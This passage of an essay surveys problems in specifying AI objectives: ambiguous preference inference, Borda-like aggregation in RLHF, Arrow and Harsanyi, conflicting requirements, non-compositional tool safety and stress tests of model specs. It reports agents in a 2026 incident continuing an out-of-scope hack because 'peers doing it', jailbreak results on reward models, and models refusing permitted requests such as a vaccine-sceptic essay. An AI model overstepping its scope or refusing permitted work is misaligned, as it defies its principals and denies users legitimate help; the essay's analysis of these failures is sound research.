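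The result about reversed signs is harder to avoid. For any pair (p, R) that fits, reversing both the reward and the way the planner responds to it gives a new pair that produces identical behaviour and is only a few symbols longer or shorter. So even if the simplest account of Ana were the sensible one, in an almost equally simple account she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and is exactly wrong about how to get it. Such a duplicate is harmless in physics, where both versions make the same predictions, but an assistant that acts on the reward would do opposite things under the two accounts. The right account may be a few symbols shorter, but that can depend on the programming language, and observing Ana can't show which language to use.

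### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share beliefs that a machine lacks if it only observes behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them.

The usual assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose what they prefer and that their mistakes are random. For two options a and b with utilities u(a) and u(b), the probability of choosing a is

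P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If a is better by 1, a person chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95% of the time. The assumption rules out the indifferent and anti-rational Anas, but it also rules out the weak-willed one, because the model counts repeated mistakes in the same direction as preferences. If Ana chooses the cake over the apple on nine evenings out of ten, the model assigns the cake a value 2.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 9), however much she regrets it every morning.

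Researchers have also built specific biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and then estimated a person's preferences and the size of the bias together. This method could account for the cake, but only because the researchers thought of that bias in advance.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although Bob has been playing as if he has them. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program,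 someone reading the code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would have to trust that a variable named "estimate from cards" actually held that estimate. The parts of a human brain have no such names.

If we asked Ana and she said she wished she had eaten the apple, most people would take that as good evidence of what she wants, but it is evidence only if we assume that her words reflect her wants better than her actions do. Such statements can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

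Even a perfect record of Ana's preferences might not amount to her values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the dominant practice in alignment assumes preferences represent values adequately. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, for example, translates the value of explainability into a preference for models that tell users how they reached a decision. Inferring values from behaviour is harder. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, note that different values can lead to the same behaviour, and that one value can support opposite conclusions. Two people who both care about the good of their community may disagree about a polluting factory because one thinks of the jobs and the other of the river. Someone who saw only their positions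 on the factory would probably infer that they had different values.

### Pooled comparisons are votes

RLHF avoids some of these difficulties by asking people which of two answers they prefer, but it normally pools many reviewers' replies and fits a single Bradley–Terry score to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this score means when the reviewers want different things. With unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up an answer's chances of beating each of the others.

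Suppose 60% of reviewers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of the reviewers prefer A to B. The best fit makes each answer's predicted wins across all opponents equal its observed wins. Since predicted wins rise with the score, the answer with more wins overall gets the higher score, and B wins many comparisons against C. The fitted model therefore predicts that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, when the true figure is 40%. More data would not correct this, because no model with one score per answer can reproduce all three percentages.

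B could be a reasonable winner. Everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of the reviewers put A last, so a committee might well settle on B as a compromise. But the committee would know that it had chosen a voting rule. A developer who fits a reward model also chooses a voting rule, usually without intending to, and that rule has some awkward properties.

The ranking of A and B depends on C. If the developer had left out C, A would have beaten B by 0.6 to 0.4. The scores a reward model learns therefore depend partly on which other answers were in the comparison set. Reviewers also have an incentive to lie. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below A's count of 1.2, and A would win.

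The most serious problem is that a comparison records which answer somebody prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

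No cleverer fitting procedure can solve this in general, as the three answers show. Suppose the minority gives B, C and A utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and consider two possible majorities:

| | Majority's utilities for A, B, C | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Case 2 | 10, 1, 0 | 6 | 4.6 |

B is better on average in Case 1 and A is better in Case 2, but people's rankings, and therefore their comparisons, are the same in both. Any method that uses only comparisons must therefore give the same answer in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that the learned ranking can be wrong even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair, as in Case 2.

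Pooling does work when reviewers differ only by random error that has the same distribution for every answer. The learned score then generally ranks answers by average utility. That assumption may be reasonable when people judge which of two summaries is clearer, but not when they judge answers to a political question. Ranking by average utility can also let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. The Borda count gives such people less influence.

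Disagreement can also come from the same people following different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpful and honest answers and the other half rewarded harmless ones. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, but it was no better than chance at recognising the more helpful of two answers to ordinary questions. A model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, and one trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. The researchers then fitted a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so disagreement showed up as a wide range. Ranking answers by the bottom of their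 range cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy at recognising the more helpful answer by two percentage points. The reward models date from 2023, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But with this method, a developer can detect a hidden disagreement without knowing who disagreed or why.

### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

A developer who dislikes the Borda count could look for a better voting rule, but a proof published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950 limits the search. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every combination of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. The group must rank x above y if everybody prefers x to y, its order of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always decide the outcome.

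The Borda count violates the condition about pairs, since removing C reverses the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair satisfies that condition but can produce an inconsistent ranking. If three equal groups rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Arrow's theorem does not establish which condition to give up. It applies only to rules based solely on rankings, so it would not apply to a system that could measure how strongly people feel on a scale common to all of them.

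John Harsanyi, another economist, showed in 1955 what such a system would have to maximise. Suppose every member of a group meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for choosing between gambles, the group's own preferences meet them too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from an added constant:

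W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

If the group also sides with any member whose preference nobody opposes, every weight is positive. This helps anyone who wants a single objective, because it reduces an enormous range of possible formulas to a list of weights.

The theorem leaves the weights open, and people's choices cannot supply them. If we multiply Ana's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, she and the group still make the same choices. In Case 1 above, B beats A with equal weights on a common scale, but A wins if each member of the majority counts about seven times as much as each member of the minority. Harsanyi's conditions permit both weightings. Somebody has to decide who is in the group, how much each member counts and how to put their utilities on one scale, and these are moral decisions.

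### When no ranking is acceptable

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside because its restrictions may not apply to AI systems. Eckersley worries that even a system with full information about everyone's wellbeing may have no acceptable way to combine it. The evidence comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Four imaginary worlds can illustrate one theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Each person's wellbeing is given as a number, and lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living.

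| World | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | A million people at 100 |
| 2 | The same million at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1 |
| 3 | As many people as in World 2, all at 2 |
| 4 | As many people as in World 2, all at 3 |

World 2 seems no worse than World 1, since everybody from World 1 is better off in it and the extra people have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as World 2 if the badly-off group is large enough, because it removes a huge inequality and improves life for nearly everybody. World 4 is better than World 3, because everybody in it is better off. Yet most people feel that some excellent world, say World 1, is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living, including World 4. Together these judgements imply that World 4 is better than itself, so any objective that ranks all four worlds consistently must contradict at least one of them.

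Learning from people does not remove the conflict, because reviewers who compared these worlds two at a time could easily endorse every step. A developer could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which to accept. He recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions not have a utility function in the strict sense.

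One alternative is a ranking with gaps, in which some pairs of outcomes have no order. Eckersley proves that a single gap is never enough, because the remaining comparisons together imply an order for that pair. Another is to give the system probabilities over complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n judgements, at least one must be 1/n or more. The system still has to decide what to do when it finds a gap or a near tie, and Eckersley admits that the options, such as doing nothing or asking a person, are not ideal.

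The theorem matters mainly for systems that have to choose between populations, such as those that allocate doctors' time across a health service, rather than for shopping assistants. Eckersley conjectures that similar cycles arise among freedom, knowledge, fairness and other goods. People face the same difficulty. Health services already choose between populations using formulas that violate somebody's moral intuitions, but officials can depart from a formula when it gives an absurd result.

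### Recent work on combining preferences

Later research has mostly confirmed that the choice of rule matters, without finding one that everybody could accept. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) brings together much of this research. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard ways of turning people's preferences into a reward can violate basic consistency conditions. The three-answer example has a fault of this kind, because the majority verdicts consistently rank A over B over C, but the fitted scores contradict that ranking. Baum and Slavkovik argued in 2025 that aggregation can move moral choices elsewhere but does not eliminate them, and Jha and colleagues showed in 2026 that improving one notion of alignment can make another worse. Tzeng and Dignum treat combining values as a normative problem and "not merely an optimization problem".

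In 2025, Gabriel and Keeling proposed a different approach, which accepts that people's values differ and would align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. People could accept these principles even when they disagree with them, much as citizens accept a law they voted against. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the search for the right values with a search for a fair process. That is true, but it may still be progress, because people who will never agree about religion often agree on how to run an election.

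Großmann raises the further difficulty that AI systems may change the preferences people later use to judge them, which no voting rule addresses. Suppose years of talking to AI agents made people more willing to let such agents act alone. A survey would then accurately show that the agents were behaving as people wanted, but the agents would have helped to produce that result.

Großmann's conclusion that alignment is not well defined goes too far for much of what people want from an AI system. If every reviewer prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks that answer higher, and so does any sum of utilities with positive weights. The choice of rule matters only where people disagree, and almost everyone agrees on some things, such as wanting an assistant to buy shoes that fit.

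### Have language models made the problem obsolete?

Language models learn about people from human writing, whereas much of the original worry about specifying values assumed a machine that knew nothing about people except what its programmers told it. That writing is full of remarks such as "she meant to stick to her diet but couldn't resist", which express the judgements about motive and weakness that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. A model trained on enough of it picks up people's normative assumptions, and if someone describes Ana's evening to a current chatbot, the chatbot will probably explain her behaviour first as weakness of will.

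Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, used this to argue against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had long warned that alignment would be very hard. One of MIRI's best-known parables, from co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is about a man who wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. The wish comes true in a way that does not keep her safe, because it left out nearly everything he cared about, including her health.

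Barnett separates three things that this debate often conflates: an AI system having knowledge of human values somewhere inside it, people having an explicit function that they can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI system caring about that function and trying to maximise it. Barnett agrees that MIRI never doubted the first and always expected trouble with the third, but argues that MIRI's writers had also described the second as hard to achieve. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, could already tell good outcomes from bad in plain words about as well as an average person, and Barnett expected that people would soon be able to use a successor as an adequate "human value function".

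A year later, Barnett argued more simply that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 had imagined a system that would follow a stated goal literally and to extremes, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. The evidence since then mostly supports Barnett on this point. Ordinary assistants do not fill a room with water when asked to fill a bucket, and a theory of alignment that implies they will is out of date.

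In a note added to the parable, Yudkowsky replies that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get a superintelligent system to *want* something that complex. The parable, he says, was never about what an AI system could understand. His reply answers people who think the parable predicted stupid machines, but it does not quite answer Barnett, who had already granted the difference between knowing and wanting. If developers have a function they can consult about human values, they no longer have to instil each value separately. They only have to make a system care about the function's output, which is much shorter to specify.

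A better answer is that a model's verdicts are themselves a proxy. People find its judgements about descriptions of outcomes reasonable in ordinary cases, but an optimiser would search for unusual ones, as Goodhart's law suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge wrongly gives top marks to one bad plan in 10,000. That would be an excellent record for assessing a handful of plans. But if a system generates a million plans, of which only ten deserve top marks, about a hundred bad ones will also get them, and a plan picked at random from the top will be bad more than nine times out of ten. A plan may also be too complicated for the judge to foresee what it would do. Barnett objects that it is unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and Yudkowsky has written that survival does not require perfect values. But the judge needed here must stay reliable under heavy search,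 which human judgement has never had to do.

Barnett also refers to *the* human value function. The phrase is harmless where people agree, but when they disagree, a model that gives one verdict has combined their views by some rule, probably one close to the Borda count if its developers trained it on pooled comparisons. "As good as an average human" fairly describes how well a model judges, but it doesn't specify whose values the model applies.

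Recent incidents suggest that good judgement does not reliably control what a system does. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, the agents recognised that people had not intended the attack, and took part anyway. One of them noted that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More knowledge of human values would not have helped that agent, because it had already worked out what its principals wanted. The same is probably true of Gui's coding models. Neither case shows how often this happens, and both involve tasks that the agents were struggling to complete. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a system will do what people want because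 it can say what that is.

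## How requirements that are harmless alone conflict together

An objective usually combines many requirements. Even if each one correctly states something that one person wants, a system may be unable to meet them all at once. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a controller for a pump in a mine. The pump should be on when the water is high, or the mine may flood. It should be off when there is methane in the air, because a spark could cause an explosion. The controller can meet both requirements on most days, but not on a day with both high water and methane.

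### What counts as a conflict

The pump example comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system should do. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, studied conflicts of this kind, which the field calls divergence. Degiovanni and colleagues give the formal definition. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the goals, and let Dom be the fixed facts about the setting, such as that a pump cannot be on and off at once. The goals diverge if there is a boundary condition B, a description of some circumstance, for which three things hold:

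1. Given Dom and B, nothing the system does can meet all n goals.
2. If we drop any one goal, the system can meet the rest, still given Dom and B.
3. B is more than the bare statement that at least one goal fails.

In the mine, B is "the water is high and there is methane". The condition about dropping a goal ensures that every goal contributes to the conflict. It also ensures that B can happen. If high water always drove the methane out of the mine, B would contradict Dom, and dropping a goal would not remove the contradiction. The last condition excludes the trivial answer "one of these goals fails", which would otherwise explain every conflict.

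An ordinary consistency check misses the problem because it only looks for one possible course of events in which the system meets every goal, such as one where the water in the mine never rises. Ana would create a similar conflict if she asked for shoes in her size that arrive before Saturday and cost at most €60, since the only pair that arrives in time costs €80. A sale could remove the conflict even if her instructions stayed the same. *ConInstruct* (2025) points out that people who write long instructions for language models may accidentally include such conflicts.

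Telephone companies met this problem on a large scale when they began to sell optional features. Call waiting plays a tone to a subscriber who is already on the phone, who can then switch to the new caller. Call forwarding when busy sends the new caller to another number. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Feature interaction*, ask what should happen when somebody with both features is on the phone and another call comes in. The exchange cannot both play the tone and forward the call, so one of the features must fail. Engineers call this a feature interaction. They typically developed and tested each feature in isolation, where this clash could not occur.

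Interactions between telephone features were common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight ordinary features and found documented interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs. When two features clashed, the network software usually switched one off, and customers had to learn which. Some interactions are useful. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gives the example of a personal directory that replaces an incoming caller's number with a nickname, and says the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective.

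Many of the methods that Calder and colleagues reviewed for resolving clashes during a call simply ended the call. That may be sensible, since losing a call does little harm and a cleverer solution might confuse people. The mine has no equally safe fallback, because switching the pump off is itself one of the two choices.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant three rules for handling orders. It must send the invoice before taking payment, because customers want to see what they are paying for. It must take payment before shipping, because some customers never pay. And it must ship before sending the invoice, because the accounts department bills only for goods that have left the warehouse. Every order has to go through all three steps.

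| Order of steps | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Invoice, payment, shipping | Ship before invoicing |
| Payment, shipping, invoice | Invoice before payment |
| Shipping, invoice, payment | Payment before shipping |

The assistant can follow any two of these rules but not all three, because together they require the invoice to go out before itself. A manager who checked the rules two at a time would approve every pair. The same problem occurs in longer loops. With ten steps and ten such rules, the assistant could follow any nine, so a manager who checked every group of nine would still find no conflict.

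For some simple requirements, checking every pair is enough to rule out a conflict. If each requirement limits the same quantity to a range, such as a price between €50 and €80, and every two ranges overlap, then some value lies in all of them. This is because the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit come from at most two of the ranges, and those two overlap. Requirements about order, or about several quantities at once, can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible. In *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System*, Kawauchi and Ohta applied a detection method to 120 combinations of telephone services and found 82 three-way interactions across 42 of them.

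### Safe tools that are unsafe together

Safety reviews that approve an assistant's tools one at a time have a similar problem. Suppose a company wants to be sure that its assistant cannot leak customer records. An assistant that can read the records but has no way to send anything out cannot leak them, and neither can one that can email outsiders but has never seen the records. The two tools could therefore each pass review, but an assistant with both could read the records and email them to outsiders.

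A property composes if the whole has it whenever each part has it alone. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that safety does not compose when a result needs several capabilities at once. The model consists of capabilities and rules by which certain capabilities together produce others. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything A makes possible. We find it by starting with A and adding whatever the rules produce until nothing new appears. A is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

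The proof needs only two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden one, f, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

The failure requires a rule with at least two inputs. If each capability followed from a single other capability, anything reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of its parts.

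The theorem is correct, but Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem rules out any general guarantee of safety based on separate reviews, but it does not show how often separate reviews fail. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities together. This figure is not a rate of unsafe combinations, because such steps are often harmless, as when a travel assistant needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

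The theorem is about a system's capabilities rather than its objectives. An assistant may be able to leak records even if doing so would serve none of its objectives. But removing a requirement from a consistent set leaves it consistent, just as removing a capability from a safe set leaves it safe. In both cases, combining two sets can create a problem that neither had alone, either an inconsistency between requirements or an unsafe mix of capabilities.

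One practical response is to list the minimal unsafe sets of capabilities, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one capability is removed, and never give an assistant every capability in one. Spera classifies recognising such a set as a problem with no known fast solution. That seems to be a mistake, because one can compute the set's closure and then recompute it with each capability left out in turn, and Spera also gives a fast method for computing closures. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, because there can be exponentially many.

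### Conflicts in a published specification

Published specifications for language models can contain hundreds of requirements. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts by creating requests that set two good values against each other. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to serve both values, and two variants in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After discarding failed attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests and selected a varied subset of 300,000.

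Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers, scored from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and then scored the models' answers by matching them to this range. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. They counted 1.5 or more as high, as when half the models score 6 and half score 3. Most of the models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

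Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec to look for faults in the specification. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole document and decided whether each answer complied. An answer failed if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers were most interested in scenarios where all five models failed. When models try different approaches, at least one should normally be acceptable, so if none is, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

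| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed nearly five times as often in the last sample as in the random one. This failure rate rose with disagreement among the models, from 0.7% in the scenarios where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

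Several of the failures involved clashing principles. A request for risky information may come from a legitimate researcher, so refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions", while answering breaks the safety rules. In another scenario, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the principles on factual accuracy, but the refusal broke another principle, that a model should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Other failures came from vague wording. Two models took opposite positions on whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, and both broke the principle of keeping to an objective point of view, though it is unclear what a neutral answer would have been.

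These rates apply to requests designed to cause trouble, not to everyday use, and they depend heavily on the judges. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. If a single judge's objection had been enough for an answer to fail, the 9.7% rate would have been 49.4%. Some of this disagreement suggests that the rules are unclear. When a user asked to have a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust put into Gen-Z slang and emojis, one judge approved of a model's refusal as conscientious, while another thought users were entitled to have their own material rewritten.

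Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a contradiction in their specification. Models may also disagree because they differ in training or ability, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, they won't disagree at all. The researchers therefore examined the text of the Model Spec directly, dividing it into 405 rules, each with a precondition for when it applies and a postcondition for what the model must then do. Two rules are inconsistent if some possible situation meets both preconditions but no response can meet both postconditions, even after taking account of the document's examples and exceptions. This closely resembles the definition of divergence for two goals, with the situation as the boundary condition.

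The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, most of them pairs of unrelated rules. Xie and colleagues grouped related rules into 32 sets and had a language model search each set for conflicts, requiring it to describe a concrete situation for each one it reported. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in reply. Under one rule, the model should change only what the user asked it to change, but under another, the code it produces should run.

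The search found only five contradictions among 405 rules, and OpenAI's developers responded positively to the list. It may have missed others, and it defined a contradiction as a conflict between two rules, so it would not count a loop like the one in the order-handling example. Still, the low number suggests that much of the trouble in the stress test came from vague rules rather than strict contradictions.

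### Values with no common measure

Developers can rewrite two rules that contradict each other, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some conflicts between values can't be resolved this way. In his view, basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for weighing a gain in one against a loss in another. Such conflicts can arise within one person, before anyone tries to combine the values of different people.

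In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses Berlin's claim to argue against fixed specifications. A utility function ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal, so it cannot completely represent values that leave some outcomes unranked. A developer who writes one anyway has to choose arbitrary weights, accept inconsistent rankings or leave some values out. Principles written in ordinary language have the same problem. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify which matters more when the two conflict, so the model still has to decide.

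A standard philosophical argument distinguishes incommensurable options from tied ones. Suppose Ana can take a job abroad or stay near her ageing parents, and after long thought she finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra €100 a year would make the job better, but she probably still wouldn't prefer it. In that case, no number could represent how good she finds staying, because it would have to equal both the job's number and the higher number of the better-paid job. Ana's preferences violate one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that a person can compare any two options.

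A sceptic could answer that Ana has a ranking but doesn't know it yet. Her hesitation is consistent with both views, and philosophers still disagree about whether Berlin was right. The difference may matter less to a developer than it seems, because a ranking that nobody can find is of little use.

### Weights, priorities and asking a person

Researchers who work on multi-objective methods accept that values are plural and give a system several scores for each option instead of one. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that each objective can then protect against pursuing the others to excess. For example, if a system scores autonomy separately from happiness, it has a reason not to make people happy by taking away their freedom.

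Suppose a platform has to decide what to do about a video of violence at a protest. The scores here are invented:

| Option | Freedom of expression | Users' safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 10 | 2 |
| Add a warning | 7 | 6 |
| Remove it | 1 | 9 |
| Remove it and suspend the author | 0 | 8 |

The platform can rule out suspending the author without comparing the two values, because removing the video alone scores higher on both. The other three options form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one score without losing on another. Spizzirri replies that the platform still has to pick one of the three, using weights, an arbitrary choice or a person's decision. A reader commenting on the essay by Smith and colleagues wrote that a formula that combines several scores into one is just a more complicated single objective. The reader still saw advantages in such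 a formula, because people can inspect the separate scores and change the formula while the system is running.

The reply shows that somebody or something must choose, but this is less damaging than it sounds, because people choose between incommensurable goods all the time and every option on the frontier has something in its favor. A series of arbitrary choices is riskier. If Ana's assistant freely swapped options that she had not ranked, it could swap the job with the extra €100 for staying near her parents, then swap that for the same job without the €100, losing her the money for nothing. The assistant can avoid this if it keeps track of the options it has given up and refuses any that are worse than those.

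Weights give a definite answer, and they often don't need to be exact. With equal weights, the warning scores 13, leaving the video up scores 12, and removing it scores 10. The warning stays in first place as long as expression gets between about 33% and 57% of the total weight. But weights mean little unless the scores are on comparable scales. If the platform measured safety out of 100, multiplying those scores by ten, removal would come first under equal weights with 91, ahead of the warning with 67 and leaving the video up with 30. Smith and colleagues list this calibration problem among the open questions. They favour formulas that penalise losses much more heavily than they reward gains, which makes it harder to sacrifice one value completely. A simple formula of this kind, −e^(−x) − e^(−y), where x and y are the scores for expression and safety, also ranks the warning first on the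 original scores. After the change of scale, it ranks leaving the video up first, while the weighted sum ranks removal first.

A priority order needs no common scale, but it lets a tiny gain in the higher value outweigh any loss in the lower one. The platform removes the video if safety comes first and leaves it up if expression does. Thresholds soften this problem, but somebody has to justify where they are set. If the platform requires a safety score of at least 5 and then maximises expression, it adds the warning, but with a threshold of 7 it removes the video. Strict priority makes more sense in the mine, where an explosion could kill people at once but a flood would probably leave time to get them out.

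OpenAI's Model Spec also uses a priority order, in which rules from a higher level of authority override those from a lower one. But 190 of the 405 rules that Xie and colleagues counted are at the top level, and the order cannot settle conflicts among those 190.

Models also don't reliably follow a ranking of values written into their instructions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values two at a time, and allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers. Those two answers made up between 48% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. The researchers then put each model's own ranking into its instructions and gave it concrete dilemmas. A few models followed their rankings more closely than before, but many, including the Claude models, followed them less closely. Earlier work by other researchers had found that such instructions helped much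 more with three values than with six. These results don't show that training a model on a ranking would fail.

The remaining possibility is to ask a person. Smith and colleagues suggest that a system with many cautious objectives may sometimes find no acceptable action, and that this could be a good time to ask. Spizzirri objects that people cannot decide every case. Whether this objection matters depends on how many cases are hard. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions a day, 1% of them are hard, and each hard one takes a person two minutes. That is about 333 hours of work a day, or roughly 42 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. The reviewers might still treat similar cases differently, and somebody has to decide in advance which cases count as hard.

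Asking also requires time and a way to ask, and the mine's controller may have neither when the water is rising. The user with the faulty code could settle that conflict in a few words, but wanted only code in reply. The model would have to put its question in a comment, which the user might not read before running the program.

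## Splitting one goal among the agents of a team

The pump controller and the coding assistant each had to meet every requirement alone. When a team of agents shares the work, somebody first has to divide the goal among them. The division can go wrong even if the goal contains no conflict and every agent works for the same principal.

People build teams of agents for several reasons. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) discusses satellites, planetary rovers and communication networks, where a central controller may be unable to reach every part of the system or may lack the computing power to work out what each part should do. People usually build teams of language models so that the agents can work in parallel, specialise, and together handle more text than one agent can.

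### A goal approximated twice

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how a goal changes on its way to the agents. The designer starts with a global specification, F\*, which describes what the whole group should do. An agent usually can't work from F\* directly. It may see only its own surroundings, and although a designer can simulate what a set of actions leads to, nobody can reliably work backwards from a desired joint result to the right action for each agent. The designer therefore writes a local specification F̂ᵢ for each agent i, typically a reward and a rule for what the agent can observe. Each agent then arrives at a policy πᵢ by training or planning:

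F\* → F̂₁, …, F̂ₙ → π₁, …, πₙ → joint behaviour

Splitting F\* into local specifications is an approximation, and so is deriving a policy from each one, since a trained agent often meets its specification only most of the time. The splitting problem arises only in teams, but the training problem also affects single systems, such as the coin-collecting agent that ran to the wrong place. Altmann and colleagues call it "emergence" when the agents meet every local specification and the group still violates F\*. They assume that F\* itself is perfect, which is rarely true but useful, because any remaining failure must then come from the splitting or the training.

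### Chasing coins and blocking a doorway

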